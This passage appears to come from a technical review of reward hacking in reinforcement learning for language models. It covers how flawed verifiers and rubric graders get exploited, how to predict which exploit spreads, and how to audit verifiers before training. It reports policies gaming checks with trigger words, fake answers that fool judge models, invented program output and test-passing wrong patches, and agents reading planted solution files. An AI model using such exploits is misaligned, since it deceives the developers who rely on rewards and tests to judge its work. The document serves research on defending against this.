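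The stricter verifier replaced the label-only one, but the comparison is close to a test of adding a gate. An answer that works with the new names nearly always works with the old ones, so a verifier that required both would accept almost the same answers. Unlike the sufficiency check, which gave credit for something extra, the new check only took credit away from answers that depended on names.

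A gap near zero doesn't prove that the policy learned to find rules. An answer could list the eastbound trains by their attributes instead of their names, such as "a red short car, or a blue car with three wheels". That list would still pass after the trains are renamed, so it wouldn't widen the gap between the two scores. The experiment also used only one kind of puzzle and one run per verifier.

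Helff and colleagues also tested finished models, all now old, on 1,000 of these problems each. GPT-5 nano gave answers that passed only under the original names on 184 of the 250 hardest problems. GPT-4o and the other models that the researchers classed as trained without verifiable rewards never did. But training with such rewards didn't always lead to shortcuts. Olmo-3 32B took none, while Olmo-3.1 32B, which was trained the same way for longer, took 13.

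### Weak and strong graders for the same rubric

For open-ended questions, developers often write a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer to that particular question. A judge model, here called the grader, decides which criteria the answer meets. If g_k is 1 when the grader accepts criterion k and 0 otherwise, and w_k is the criterion's weight, the reward is

R = (w_1g_1 + … + w_ng_n) / (w_1 + … + w_n)

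In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared two graders on medical and science questions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, keeping the rubrics and training settings the same for both. The weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, wrongly accepted 10.3% of medical criteria and 19.8% of science criteria. The strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, wrongly accepted 4.8% and 5.5%, respectively.

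Mahmoud and colleagues measured these error rates against a panel of three judges from different companies: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The panel also graded the policy's answers during training, but its grades didn't affect the reward. At each checkpoint, they took the criteria that the training grader had just begun to accept and calculated what share, by weight, all three judges rejected. If the grader newly accepts 20 equally weighted criteria and all three judges reject 13 of them, the rate is 65%.

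| Grader | Wrong new credits, medical | Wrong new credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Random changes in the weak grader's verdicts probably don't fully explain the rise under that grader. They do make up more of the new credits as real improvement slows, but they would remove about as many credits as they add, and the weak grader's total score kept rising. The panel's score for the same medical policy peaked at 0.38 and ended at 0.36.

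The same pattern appears on an outside test, HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. The policy trained with the weak grader rose from 0.214 before training to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277. With the strong grader, it reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. Even with the weak grader, the policy ended above its starting score, so the exploitation removed only part of the gain.

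The graders' mistakes followed patterns that a policy could exploit. In 36% of the cases where credit was wrongly given, the grader accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, such as a recommendation without the required contrast between two categories. In 35%, it treated something the answer only implied as stated. In the rest, it accepted a related idea instead of the required one. The strong grader made about one-seventh as many mistakes, but they were of the same kinds and in nearly the same proportions.

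The panel is a useful but inexact reference. On answers that medical experts had also graded, the strong grader agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did (80.2 for the grader, 79.7 to 80.9 for the panel). Some of the strong grader's apparent errors may therefore be disagreements between equally good judges, and the comparison would miss any errors they all share. The difference between the weak and strong graders is more convincing than either rate alone, although each rate comes from a single training run.

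*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows why it matters when judges share errors. Policies trained with judges that didn't reason before scoring earned more and more reward from those judges while a stronger judge rated them lower. Gupta and Joshi report that policies trained with reasoning judges also did well with the stronger judge, but partly because they had learned to fool it. One such policy won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark scored by a language model.

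Removing criteria at random can reduce exploitation without a better grader. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) ignored between a third and a half of each rubric's criteria during training, making a new random selection at every step and applying it to the whole group of answers. A trick aimed at one criterion, such as a tidy summary that always passes as "well-organized", then no longer earns credit every time. Late in training on science questions, a stronger judge gave 57.4% to the policy trained with half the criteria ignored and 50.4% to the one trained with all of them. On medical questions the difference was only 1.9 points. Every version still declined from its peak, which was close to 70% on the science questions, so the method slowed the exploitation but did not stop it.

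### When the grader is right and the rubric is incomplete

A perfect grader can still give full marks to a bad answer. *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The rubric checks only the capital, so the answer meets it in full.

The difference between the training reward and the real quality of an answer, measured on the same scale, has two parts:

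reward − quality = (grader's score − correct rubric score) + (correct rubric score − quality)

Verifier error occurs when the grader misapplies the rubric, and specification error occurs when the rubric itself has the wrong criteria or leaves some out. Gupta and Joshi note that a better judge fixes only verifier error. Arunkumar and colleagues' sufficiency check is a pure case of specification error. The eight cited features did settle the decision, so the check gave the correct result, but it tested for the wrong thing. Similarly, the tiny steps that earned credit in mathematics were correct, but correctness was the wrong thing to check for.

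Mahmoud and colleagues looked for specification error by asking the panel to compare the untrained base model with the policy trained using the strong medical grader, and to rate both from 1 to 7. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4% when they didn't.

| Quality | Base model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
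| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

By weight, 90.2% of the rubrics' criteria rewarded answers for including a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature, and only 8.6% rewarded them for avoiding errors or other faults. During training, the share of presence criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers nearly tripled in length and contained more false claims. A rubric can list the facts an answer should include but not every false or irrelevant thing it might say.

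This evidence doesn't establish that the balance of criteria caused the decline, because nobody retrained the policy with a different balance. The instructions to the judges without the rubric also matter, because they required the judges to count false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. That standard is reasonable for medical advice, but it penalizes the kind of answer the rubric encouraged. On HealthBench questions, the overall rating of the trained policy fell by only 0.24 points, and a majority of judges preferred the base model in 57% of the comparisons with a clear winner on both measures.

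A stronger grader still reduced the harm. On medical questions, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak grader and 0.95 with the strong one. On science questions, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak grader and 0.31 with the strong one. Fixing the remaining decline would require changing the rubric.

### Adding a bad criterion to a good rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues changed the grader but not the criteria, so their runs don't measure the effect of adding a check. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested that effect directly in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on an ordinary rubric score, then repeated the training with a bonus of 0.5 for a feature unrelated to quality, such as praise for the answer itself. If the rubric score runs from 0 to 1, an answer that scores 0.4 and includes such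 praise gets 0.9 in total, more than an answer that scores 0.8 without it.

| Reward, trained on medical questions | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No training | 42.8 |
| Rubric alone | 47.4 |
| Rubric and bonus for certain words | 44.4 |
| Rubric and bonus for blessings | 43.2 |
| Rubric and bonus for self-praise | 36.1 |

All three bonuses reduced the benefit of training, and the one for self-praise left the model worse than before training. The rubric score was still part of the reward in every run, but it didn't prevent the policy from optimizing for the bonus. The bonuses were deliberately bad and large, so these effects may not be typical of added criteria.

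A bad bonus didn't always cause trouble, however. Wang, Hao and colleagues tried the same four bonuses on medical questions and on a set of instruction-following tasks. In two of the eight runs, the policy never learned to exploit the bonus, probably because it rarely produced what the bonus rewarded. Those two bonuses were for a particular format on medical questions and for blessings on instruction-following tasks.

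## What predicts whether a policy will exploit a check

Training can work well despite many verifier errors. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on the short Python problems in MBPP while reversing some of the test results. With 20% of the results reversed, the policy's average score late in training was within 1 point of the 89.0 it reached with correct results. With 30% reversed, it was 2 points lower. On this evidence, a second check with a few flaws should do little harm.

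The objection holds for random errors but not for errors the policy can learn to trigger. The damage from learnable errors depends on how often the policy produces the trigger and how much reward the trigger earns compared with everything else the policy does.

### Why random errors mostly slow training down

Suppose a verifier accepts 10% of wrong responses and rejects 20% of correct ones. A correct response then earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.1, a difference of 0.7, compared with 1 under a perfect verifier. This difference is the Youden index, J, which is one minus the sum of the two error rates.

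GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which removes any reward that correct and wrong responses earn equally. It then divides by the standard deviation, σ, so the average advantage of correct responses is J/σ higher than that of wrong ones, where J is the difference between their average rewards. Random errors shrink J, but training still favours correct responses as long as J is above zero.

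Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, use this gap to model how the share of wrong responses, p, changes during training:

dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate. Only J can be negative, so its sign determines the direction of change. If J is positive, wrong responses die out. If J is zero, the verifier is no better than chance and nothing changes on average. If J is negative, wrong responses take over. The size of J affects only the speed, and training at J = 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps as at J = 1. When Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems with simulated errors, accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

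Real training stops after a fixed budget, so slower learning usually means a lower final score. Some models are also more fragile than the equation predicts. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Lv that reversed the rewards on a share of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a 500-problem sample of MATH when 40% were reversed, compared with 75.9% when none were reversed. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed, although J was still 0.4.

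The way Plesner and colleagues added errors also helped their policy. In their main experiment, they reversed the results for every response to a problem at once, which turns each advantage A into −A. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is

(1 − p)A − pA = (1 − 2p)A

With p = 0.2, that is 0.6A, which is weaker but in the same direction. Reversing verdicts on individual responses is worse because it changes which responses in a group get the same reward. If one response in eight is correct, its advantage is +2.65. If the verifier also accepts one wrong response, both get +1.73. With 10% of responses or single test results reversed independently, the best scores of two models were 3.0 to 4.6 points below those from error-free training. With 10% of whole groups reversed, the best scores were less than 1 point below. J was 0.8 in both cases, so it doesn't capture this difference.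 Most of the independent-error results come from only one or two seeds.

Plesner and colleagues also drew new errors each time the policy attempted a problem, so no wrong response was reliably rewarded. When they replaced the tests with a 30-billion-parameter judge model, the best score was 87.1, compared with 90.0 with the tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the best score was 70.4, and the reward from the judge kept rising while the true score fell. They ran each judge only once, but the result with the smaller judge looks like exploitation. They state that their results don't establish a general level of error that training can tolerate. Even at an error rate of 20%, the confidence interval includes a loss of 2.9 points.

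### Errors that the policy can trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random errors with errors tied to a feature of the response. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a verifier that was exact apart from one planted error. Qwen3-1.7B-Base had an accuracy of 20.6% before training, and the table gives its accuracy afterward.

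| Planted error | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 85.6% |
| Accepts half of wrong responses at random | 82.2% |
| Rejects half of correct responses at random | 84.1% |
| Rejects correct responses in a common format | 85.2% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% |

Accepting half of all wrong responses led to a drop of 3.4 points, while accepting every response that contained one particular word led to a drop of 85. The same pattern appeared in two larger models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters.

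The policy wrote a short program and invented the output, rather than just adding the word "python" to its usual work. "Certainly" did less damage because the policy could open with that word and then do the sum properly. A response that opened with it earned the full reward whether or not the sum was right, so the policy had little reason to improve further.

Egashira and colleagues measured this difference with what they call the conditional advantage. Before training, they scored the policy's responses with the true reward and averaged the advantages of the ones containing the trigger. A negative value means the trigger tends to come with wrong answers. They then trained 51 policies, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four examples show how the conditional advantage combines with frequency.

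| Trigger | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

The phrase that triggered the collapse, "reason step by step", was both common and associated with wrong answers. The policy learned to repeat the prompt, which contained the phrase, and never gave an answer. "Let me verify" was also associated with wrong answers, but it was rarer, and it appeared less often as the policy learned to do the sums. A model that never wrote "python" before training was unaffected by the "python" error.

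The verifier's error rate predicted these outcomes poorly. In another test, Egashira and colleagues started with a verifier that accepted answers slightly above or below the correct one, then narrowed it to accept errors on only one side. The narrower verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the policy ended up worse, probably because training kept pushing its answers in one direction.

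Making the trigger unreliable helped a great deal. When "python" worked 80% of the time, training was much slower but didn't fully collapse. When it worked half the time, the policy didn't exploit it and learned almost as well as with an exact verifier. This is probably because a "python" response, which was nearly always wrong, earned about 0.5 on average. Once the policy could solve more than half of the sums, that was a below-average score, so training made these responses rarer.

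An added gate might stop a cheat even if it catches only half the attempts, as long as it catches them at random and the policy can often earn the reward without cheating. If the gate always misses the same half, the policy would still have a reliable exploit.

A gate's false negatives can also change how the policy responds. In an extreme case, Egashira and colleagues rejected every answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model learned to confuse the language detector by repeating English words. Both then learned the sums, so the check delayed learning but didn't prevent it.

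### Exposure: how often an exploit earns a reward

Judge models accept many kinds of nonsense, but a policy usually exploits only one kind at first. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict which one by measuring the judge and the policy before training. An exploit's exposure is the share of the starting policy's responses that contain it, multiplied by the share of those that the judge accepts. Multiplying by the number of responses in a training step gives the rewards the exploit earns per step:

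rewards per step = responses per step × frequency × acceptance rate

If a policy samples 256 responses per step, 2% of them use an exploit, and the judge accepts 60% of those, the exploit is rewarded about 3 times per step (256 × 0.02 × 0.6). The policy can't learn an exploit it never produces, even if the judge would always accept it.

Lyu and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and 14 kinds of fake answer, such as "{", "Thought process:" and bare claims of correctness. The model produced only 19 of these on its own in 174,760 responses, too few for any exploit to take hold. So they fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, replacing some with fakes. Each kind made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and they rotated these shares across three starting policies to vary an exploit's frequency without changing the judge.

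They then ran GRPO 36 times for 300 steps each, using seven judges across the runs, and recorded each exploit's exposure before training. An exploit took hold in 12 runs, and in all 12 the one with the highest exposure took hold first. Acceptance rate alone predicted the first exploit in 6 of the 12 runs, and frequency alone in 2. In 5 runs, the first exploit was neither the most frequent nor the most readily accepted.

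No exploit that earned fewer than 1.92 rewards per step took hold in these runs. Above that rate, an exploit that earned twice as many rewards per step took hold in about half as many steps, which suggests that exploits need a roughly similar total number of rewards to take hold. Those that took hold had earned between 234 and 804 rewards by then.

The fake answers made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data, far more than is likely in practice. Lyu and colleagues therefore ran six more tests with only two exploits, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the data. They chose each pair so that one exploit was more frequent and the judge accepted the other more readily. The next table shows two of these runs, both with the same judge.

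| Run | Exploit | Frequency | Acceptance rate | Rewards per step | Took hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Claim that an "advanced algorithm" confirmed the answer | 2.1% | 61% | 3.3 | Step 60 |
| A | Claim that theorems prove the answer | 0.6% | 90% | 1.4 | No |
| B | Claim that theorems prove the answer | 1.4% | 90% | 3.2 | Step 60 |
| B | Fake system message | 1.9% | 30% | 1.4 | No |

The exploit with the higher exposure won in all six tests. The claim about theorems lost in run A and won in run B, although the judge accepted it equally often in both runs.

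Exposure also helps explain why the policy in Huang and colleagues' experiment exploited the fine-tuned judge but not the less accurate one it came from. Lyu and colleagues measured individual strings and found that the fine-tuned judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems and the original judge on 13%, a difference that Huang and colleagues' averages for lone symbols had hidden. For "Thought process:", the rates were 61% and 37%. When Lyu and colleagues trained the same starting policies against both judges, an exploit took hold in all three runs with the fine-tuned judge but in only one with the original, where an exploit earned more than 1.92 rewards per step. The judges' prompts also differed, as they had in Huang and colleagues' experiment.

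In four further runs, Lyu and colleagues added a rule that rejected one kind of fake answer. When the rule blocked the exploit that had previously taken hold, another took hold only 10 or 20 steps later than the first had. Exposure correctly predicted which exploit would take hold in three of the four runs, while the acceptance rate did so in none. Blocking the most readily accepted exploit may therefore have little effect if the policy rarely produces it.

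Exposure predicts only the first exploit. In three of the six runs with two exploits, the second exploit overtook the first within 130 steps. In each case, the judge accepted the second exploit more often. Once most responses in a group use the first exploit, the average reward is close to what that exploit earns, so only responses that the judge accepts more often can become more common. A developer who predicts only the first exploit could miss one that matters later.

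The evidence also comes from a single small policy giving arithmetic-style answers, and the researchers planted the exploits. A larger policy might find an unlisted exploit, and nobody can calculate the exposure of an exploit they don't know about.

### Why exploits spread on hard problems

In experiments by Lyu and colleagues, exploits spread only when the problems were hard. They trained policies in 12 pairs of runs that differed only in problem difficulty. The original model had solved the hard problems once or twice in eight attempts and the easy ones five to seven times. An exploit took hold on the hard problems in 7 pairs and on the easy problems in none, even though some exploits earned up to 9.4 rewards per step on the easy problems.

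One reason is that GRPO gives a reward more weight when it is rare. In this experiment, an accepted response has an advantage of √(7(1 − q)/(8q)), where q is the fraction of the group that the judge accepts. This is slightly lower than the usual √((1 − q)/q) because the software divides by seven instead of eight when it estimates the variance. The advantage is 2.47 when the judge accepts one response in eight and 0.94 when it accepts four. At the start of training, the exploitable judges accepted about a fifth of responses on hard problems and nearly two-thirds on easy ones, so the advantage of an accepted exploit was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones.

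Failed attempts matter too, because training penalises an exploit whenever the judge rejects it. If a judge accepts a share a of an exploit's attempts and a share q of all responses, the exploit's average advantage is about

(a − q) / √(q(1 − q))

An exploit that works 60% of the time has an average advantage of +1.0 if the judge accepts 20% of all responses, and −0.1 if it accepts 65%. The same exploit therefore spreads on hard problems and slowly declines on easy ones. When Lyu and colleagues multiplied the average advantage by the exploit's frequency, they again predicted all 12 first exploits. The product was also slightly better than exposure alone at predicting which exploits would spread at all, because exposure overrates exploits on easy problems.

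The formula also shows how a strict gate could make training reinforce an exploit it would otherwise discourage. Suppose the judge accepts 65% of all responses, and the developer adds a gate that cuts this to 33% by rejecting correct answers. If the exploit still passes 60% of the time, its average advantage rises from −0.1 to about +0.6, although its exposure hasn't changed.

The sets of hard and easy problems drew on different sources in different proportions, which could have affected the gap in acceptance rates. But the gap was about as large when Lyu and colleagues looked at problems from only one source.

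### When one wrong answer works on many problems

An exploit such as "{" can fit any problem, while an ordinary wrong answer usually passes on only a few. Li and colleagues derive a formula for when a shared wrong answer spreads. Suppose the policy gives the wrong answer 24 equally often on all problems. The verifier accepts that answer on a share u of the problems, and it accepts a share V of all the policy's responses. If training subtracts the average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the answer has an advantage of 1 − V where it passes and −V where it fails. Averaged over all problems, that is

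u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V

Training tends to strengthen a wrong answer if the share of problems on which the check accepts it is larger than the policy's overall pass rate. For example, an answer accepted on 40% of problems gains probability when the policy passes 30% of the time, but loses it once the pass rate reaches 60%. This is the same comparison as a − q in the formula for hard problems, which Lyu and colleagues tested on real judges.

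In the full version of the formula, Li and colleagues weight each problem by how often the policy gives the wrong answer on it and how strongly an update on it affects the other problems. A wrong answer that the verifier accepts on only a few problems can therefore still become more common if the policy gives it mainly on those problems. The formula doesn't include the verifier's overall error rate. When they varied the error rate and the number of problems sharing a wrong answer by the same amount, the number of problems explained 43% of the variation in how much cheating changed, and the error rate explained 12%.

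The effect was much stronger with GRPO than in the main experiment. A wrong answer that passed on all 64 multiplication problems gained 66 percentage points in its share of the reward. The share switched from shrinking to growing when the answer passed on about 27% of the problems, but this point varied with the training method. Other effects in the model were about as strong as the one in the formula, so the formula indicates a direction, not a precise threshold.

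Li and colleagues then asked which errors a developer should fix first. Their verifier accepted two wrong answers on each problem, one that was the same on every problem and one that was different each time. One repair made the verifier reject the shared answer, and the other made it reject all the separate ones. Both repairs fixed the same number of errors, so they left the verifier with the same error rate.

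After training, the policy was right 98.7% of the time with the shared answer removed and 90.9% with the separate answers removed. At a higher learning rate, the gap grew from 8 points to 38. The training reward was above 0.97 in every case, so the developer couldn't have used it to tell which repair was better.

The size of that gap comes from a toy task in which the researchers taught the policy the wrong answers in advance. Nobody has yet measured the weighted share for a full-size language model. Li and colleagues present the link between their results and other studies as a hypothesis.

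### Errors that do no harm, and partial credit that does

Some verifier errors never affect training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse a simplified policy in which learning about one response doesn't spill over to others. Training changes the score that determines a response's probability at the rate

probability of the response × (its reward − the average reward)

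An error on a very improbable response therefore has almost no effect. The same is true of an error that leaves the response's reward below average. For example, if a wrong answer should earn 0 but earns 0.3, it still becomes less likely when the average is 0.5. This second case needs a graded reward, because an accept-or-reject verifier gives every accepted response a reward of 1, which can't be below the average.

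The limit that Shang and colleagues prove on a response's probability shrinks exponentially with training time, so an exploit that is rare enough to ignore in a short run could matter in a long one.

Partial credit can slow learning even when it rewards real progress. Suppose the best response earns 1, a mediocre one earns 0.8 and everything else earns −1. If the mediocre response is much more common at the start, training first concentrates on it. The average reward then approaches 0.8, which leaves the best response with only a small advantage and very little probability. Shang and colleagues prove that the resulting delay can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough at the start. Giving the mediocre response a low reward can speed up learning, even though it is technically an error.

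In a test of this idea, Qwen3-1.7B was trained to follow two instructions at once. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave one point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier, the half-point reward could lead the policy to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward let it learn both. When the two were about equally easy, the policy usually learned both with either reward.

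This is a reason to use a second check as a gate instead of adding its score, as long as the policy sometimes passes both checks. If it never does, a gate gives it nothing to learn from. In some of the experiments by Shang and colleagues, half points worked when the all-or-nothing reward failed.

Turning these principles into one overall score for a verifier is harder. Shang and colleagues excluded errors likely to be harmless from the standard accuracy measure for reward models, which score responses to open-ended requests. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each and checked how well the adjusted measure predicted real improvement. It usually did better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlation with real improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Predicting which of several known exploits will spread first has been much easier than predicting how good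 a policy will be after training with a given verifier.

### Using audits to correct training

All these predictions depend on knowing which accepted responses are wrong, and the training record doesn't show that. Moya and colleagues prove that, as a result, no adjustment a developer makes based only on the record can guarantee less cheating without losing correct responses. Suppose a verifier accepts two kinds of response, A and B. The record looks the same whether A is correct and B is a cheat or the reverse. An adjustment that makes B rarer reduces cheating in the first case but removes correct responses in the second.

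Moya and colleagues overcome this limit with audits, which reveal whether some of the accepted responses are correct. Their method finds the change to the policy's parameters that would most reduce the audited cheats, then removes the part that would affect the overall acceptance rate. Because the correction leaves the acceptance rate unchanged, any probability it takes from cheats goes to correct responses.

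The researchers tested it on the digit-replacement task in which ordinary GRPO had left only 2.2% of responses correct. The share was 97.2% when they audited every accepted response and 95.2% when they audited a random quarter of them. The policy had only half a billion parameters, and they had taught it the cheat before training. Their mathematical guarantee assumes that the audits cover every cheat the policy produces, so it doesn't extend to the runs with partial audits. Because the audits influence training, a developer needs a separate oracle to evaluate the result.

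Egashira and colleagues tried a simpler approach: replacing the flawed verifier with an exact one at regular intervals. For errors that had only held learning back, such as the one triggered by "Certainly", using the exact verifier in one step out of ten was mostly enough. The policy kept using the trigger word but learned to combine it with correct sums. For "python", one step in ten only slowed the collapse, and preventing it required using the exact verifier in every second step.

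## How to attack a verifier before training against it

The following procedure looks for unknown exploits before a long training run finds them:

1. Generate wrong responses and see which ones the verifier accepts.
2. Measure how often the policy produces them.
3. Repair the verifier and test the repair.
4. Attack the repaired verifier.
5. Train briefly with and without the added check, and compare the two policies using an oracle.

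What to look for depends on how the added check is combined with the first one. With a fallback, the main targets are wrong responses that the first check rejected. With a gate, the main risk is rejecting correct responses while cheats still pass. With a weighted sum, the developer should look for anything that earns points without solving the task.

### Altering answers to expose bugs

Fuzzing means running a program on many deliberately awkward inputs to find bugs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies it to verifiers for arithmetic, tool calls and short programs. Each test case starts from a task with a known answer and makes a change with a predictable effect on correctness. For example, if the answer to a sum is 5, one altered response includes 5 in the working but gives 7 as the final answer. Other altered responses use the wrong tool name in a tool call, or contain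 a program that prints the expected output instead of returning it.

A loose verifier with planted bugs and a strict verifier both check every response. If only the loose verifier accepts a wrong response, that response is a candidate exploit, and the type of change helps identify the bug. Ray then fixed the bugs one at a time.

| Verifier | Wrong responses accepted at first | Still accepted after each fix |
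|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100 of 120 | Require a marked final answer: 28. Reject contradictory answers: 28. Tighten the numerical tolerance: 0. |
| Tool calls | 437 of 500 | Check the tool's name: 374. Check the values: 187. Reject extra fields: 124. Reject duplicate fields: 62. Allow no surrounding text: 0. |
| Programs | 55 of 100 | Check returned values, not printed text: 26. Add hidden tests: 0. |

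These zeros show only that the fixes work on the bugs Ray planted. The strict verifiers could still contain other errors, because the same list of bugs guided both the changes and the fixes. A mistake shared by the loose and strict verifiers would also go unnoticed, since the two would agree.

A verifier may even accept no wrong responses because it checked none of them. Ray ran 80 wrong tool calls through jsonschema, a widely used format checker, and it accepted none. But it couldn't parse any of them, so the result doesn't show how it treats a well-formed call with the wrong values. An audit should therefore report how many responses the verifier could parse, and include correct responses that it should accept.

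Math-verify, an open-source answer matcher, accepted 10 of 60 responses that Ray had labelled wrong. All 10 mentioned the right value in a sentence without marking it as the final answer. Whether accepting them is a bug depends on whether the developer wants to require a marked final answer. A stricter matcher accepted none of the 60 and all 40 correct responses, but it failed to parse 24 of the 100 responses, compared with 10 for math-verify.

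Ray ran a simple search over a fixed set of response templates rather than training a language model. The reward from the loose arithmetic verifier reached 0.967, while only 15.4% of responses were correct. This confirms that feedback from the reward is enough to find such bugs, but the templates already contained the exploits.

### Damaging correct solutions

Another way to generate cases is to start from a correct solution and damage it. The action sequences that annotators recorded for *Gaia2* suit this method. For the earlier task of messaging colleagues and ordering a cab if nobody replies, a developer could change the recorded actions and check whether the verifier gives the right verdict each time.

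| Change | Correct verdict |
|---|---|
| Ask the same question in different words | Pass |
| Read the calendar twice before sending anything | Pass |
| Order the cab 10 seconds late | Pass |
| Order the cab 40 seconds late | Fail |
| Leave out one colleague | Fail |
| Replace a message with template code | Fail |

The first three changes test for false negatives and the last three for false positives. These altered solutions complement hand-labelled attempts such as the 450 in *Gaia2*, on which the verifier agreed with the human label 98% of the time and passed 95% of the real successes. Labelled attempts show how a verifier treats what agents already do, and altered solutions can add cases that agents might produce later.

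Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, used this approach on scientific tasks whose answers are data, such as fitted parameters or reconstructed maps. Rajan scaled the reference answers, shuffled them, cut them short or added noise. Of 40 graders, 35 accepted no clearly wrong answers. Four accepted answers that were scaled or corrupted too far, and one gave full marks to an answer whose key values had been replaced with "not a number".

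An AI agent told to attack the same tasks found none of these faults. It scored zero on all 61 tasks it finished, including four of the five with faulty graders. The agent was looking for a shortcut, while the altered answers revealed tolerances that were too wide. A developer who used only one of these methods would have missed faults the other can find.

### Searching for exploits with a model

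For a judge model, the number of possible fake answers is far too large to list by hand. *AdvJudge-Zero* describes a search that uses the judge's own predictions to find candidates. The researchers gave the judge a question and had it continue the text from the point where a solution would begin. They kept the most probable continuations of one to seven tokens, submitted each as a complete response, and recorded which ones the judge marked correct.

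Six general-purpose judges were tested on four datasets with hundreds of strings. In 22 of the 24 combinations, more than 90% of the questions had at least one string that fooled the judge. A typical single string worked on about 30% of questions. One judge, Qwen3-30B, accepted the word "Okay" as a full answer on 50% to 87% of questions, depending on the dataset.

The strings are ordinary enough for a policy to write, unlike the ones Tiwari and colleagues found using gradients. But a policy usually writes more than a few tokens. When added to the end of a wrong solution, the strings fooled Omni-Judge, the most vulnerable judge, on 58.1% of questions and the Qwen and Gemma judges on at most 23%.

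For code, Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write incorrect patches that would pass the existing tests on 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The first version of the paper reported success on 14 tasks, or 28.5%, which is the figure Gupta and Joshi cite. Rajan later compared how the patches and the reference solutions behaved, and found that on three of the 14 tasks, the only patches that passed were correct fixes. The corrected rate is 11 of 49, or 22.4%.

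Even the corrected figure depends on what counts as wrong. It falls to 16.3% if we count only patches that a person judges to be hacks, and to 8.2% if we count only patches that fail on an input mentioned in the task description. A stronger attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, succeeded on 57.8% of tasks when it could see part of the reference solution and on 32.0% when it couldn't. A hackability rate therefore depends on the attacker as well as the test suite.

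### How often the policy produces the exploit

Two training experiments in *AdvJudge-Zero* show why finding strings that fool a verifier isn't enough to predict whether a policy will learn to cheat. In three of the four datasets, the search found at least one string that fooled Omni-Judge on 96% or more of the questions. Yet a small policy trained against Omni-Judge did not learn to cheat. Most of the strings that worked imitated chat formatting, and the policy never wrote anything like them.

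The opposite happened with general-verifier, the judge that held up in Huang and colleagues' experiments. The strings fooled it on fewer than 4% of questions in every dataset, but when the researchers used it as the reward, all five training runs collapsed. The policy wrote solutions that stopped before giving an answer, and the judge supplied an answer in its own reasoning and then approved it. Huang and colleagues had shown the judge only an extracted final answer, which may be why they didn't see this failure.

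An audit should include the policy's own failures, especially empty, unfinished and repetitive responses. The developer can easily collect these by sampling the starting policy on training problems and picking out the wrong responses that the verifier accepts. Zhang audited weak test suites this way. Gupta and Joshi add that repairing the 18 worst suites would have removed about half of the reward given to wrong programs.

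A verifier can accept wrong solutions that models rarely submit. Rajan found exploits for 9 of 112 tasks in DeepSWE 1.1, a programming benchmark. But he examined 1,344 passing patches from five leading models on most of the same tasks and confirmed only 12 (0.9%) as wrong. This is a lower bound, because he counted a patch only if it behaved differently from the reference on a stated requirement and three model reviews agreed that it was wrong.

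### Planting an exploit that can be detected

Measuring how often an agent cheats usually requires a person or a judge model to read its work. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) avoids this by planting exploits whose use a program can detect. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) applied the idea to 89 command-line tasks by putting the solution and the tests in a folder called "admin" and logging every attempt to open those files.

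| Instruction | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 47.7% |
| A vague warning not to exploit vulnerabilities | 15.9% | 59.8% |
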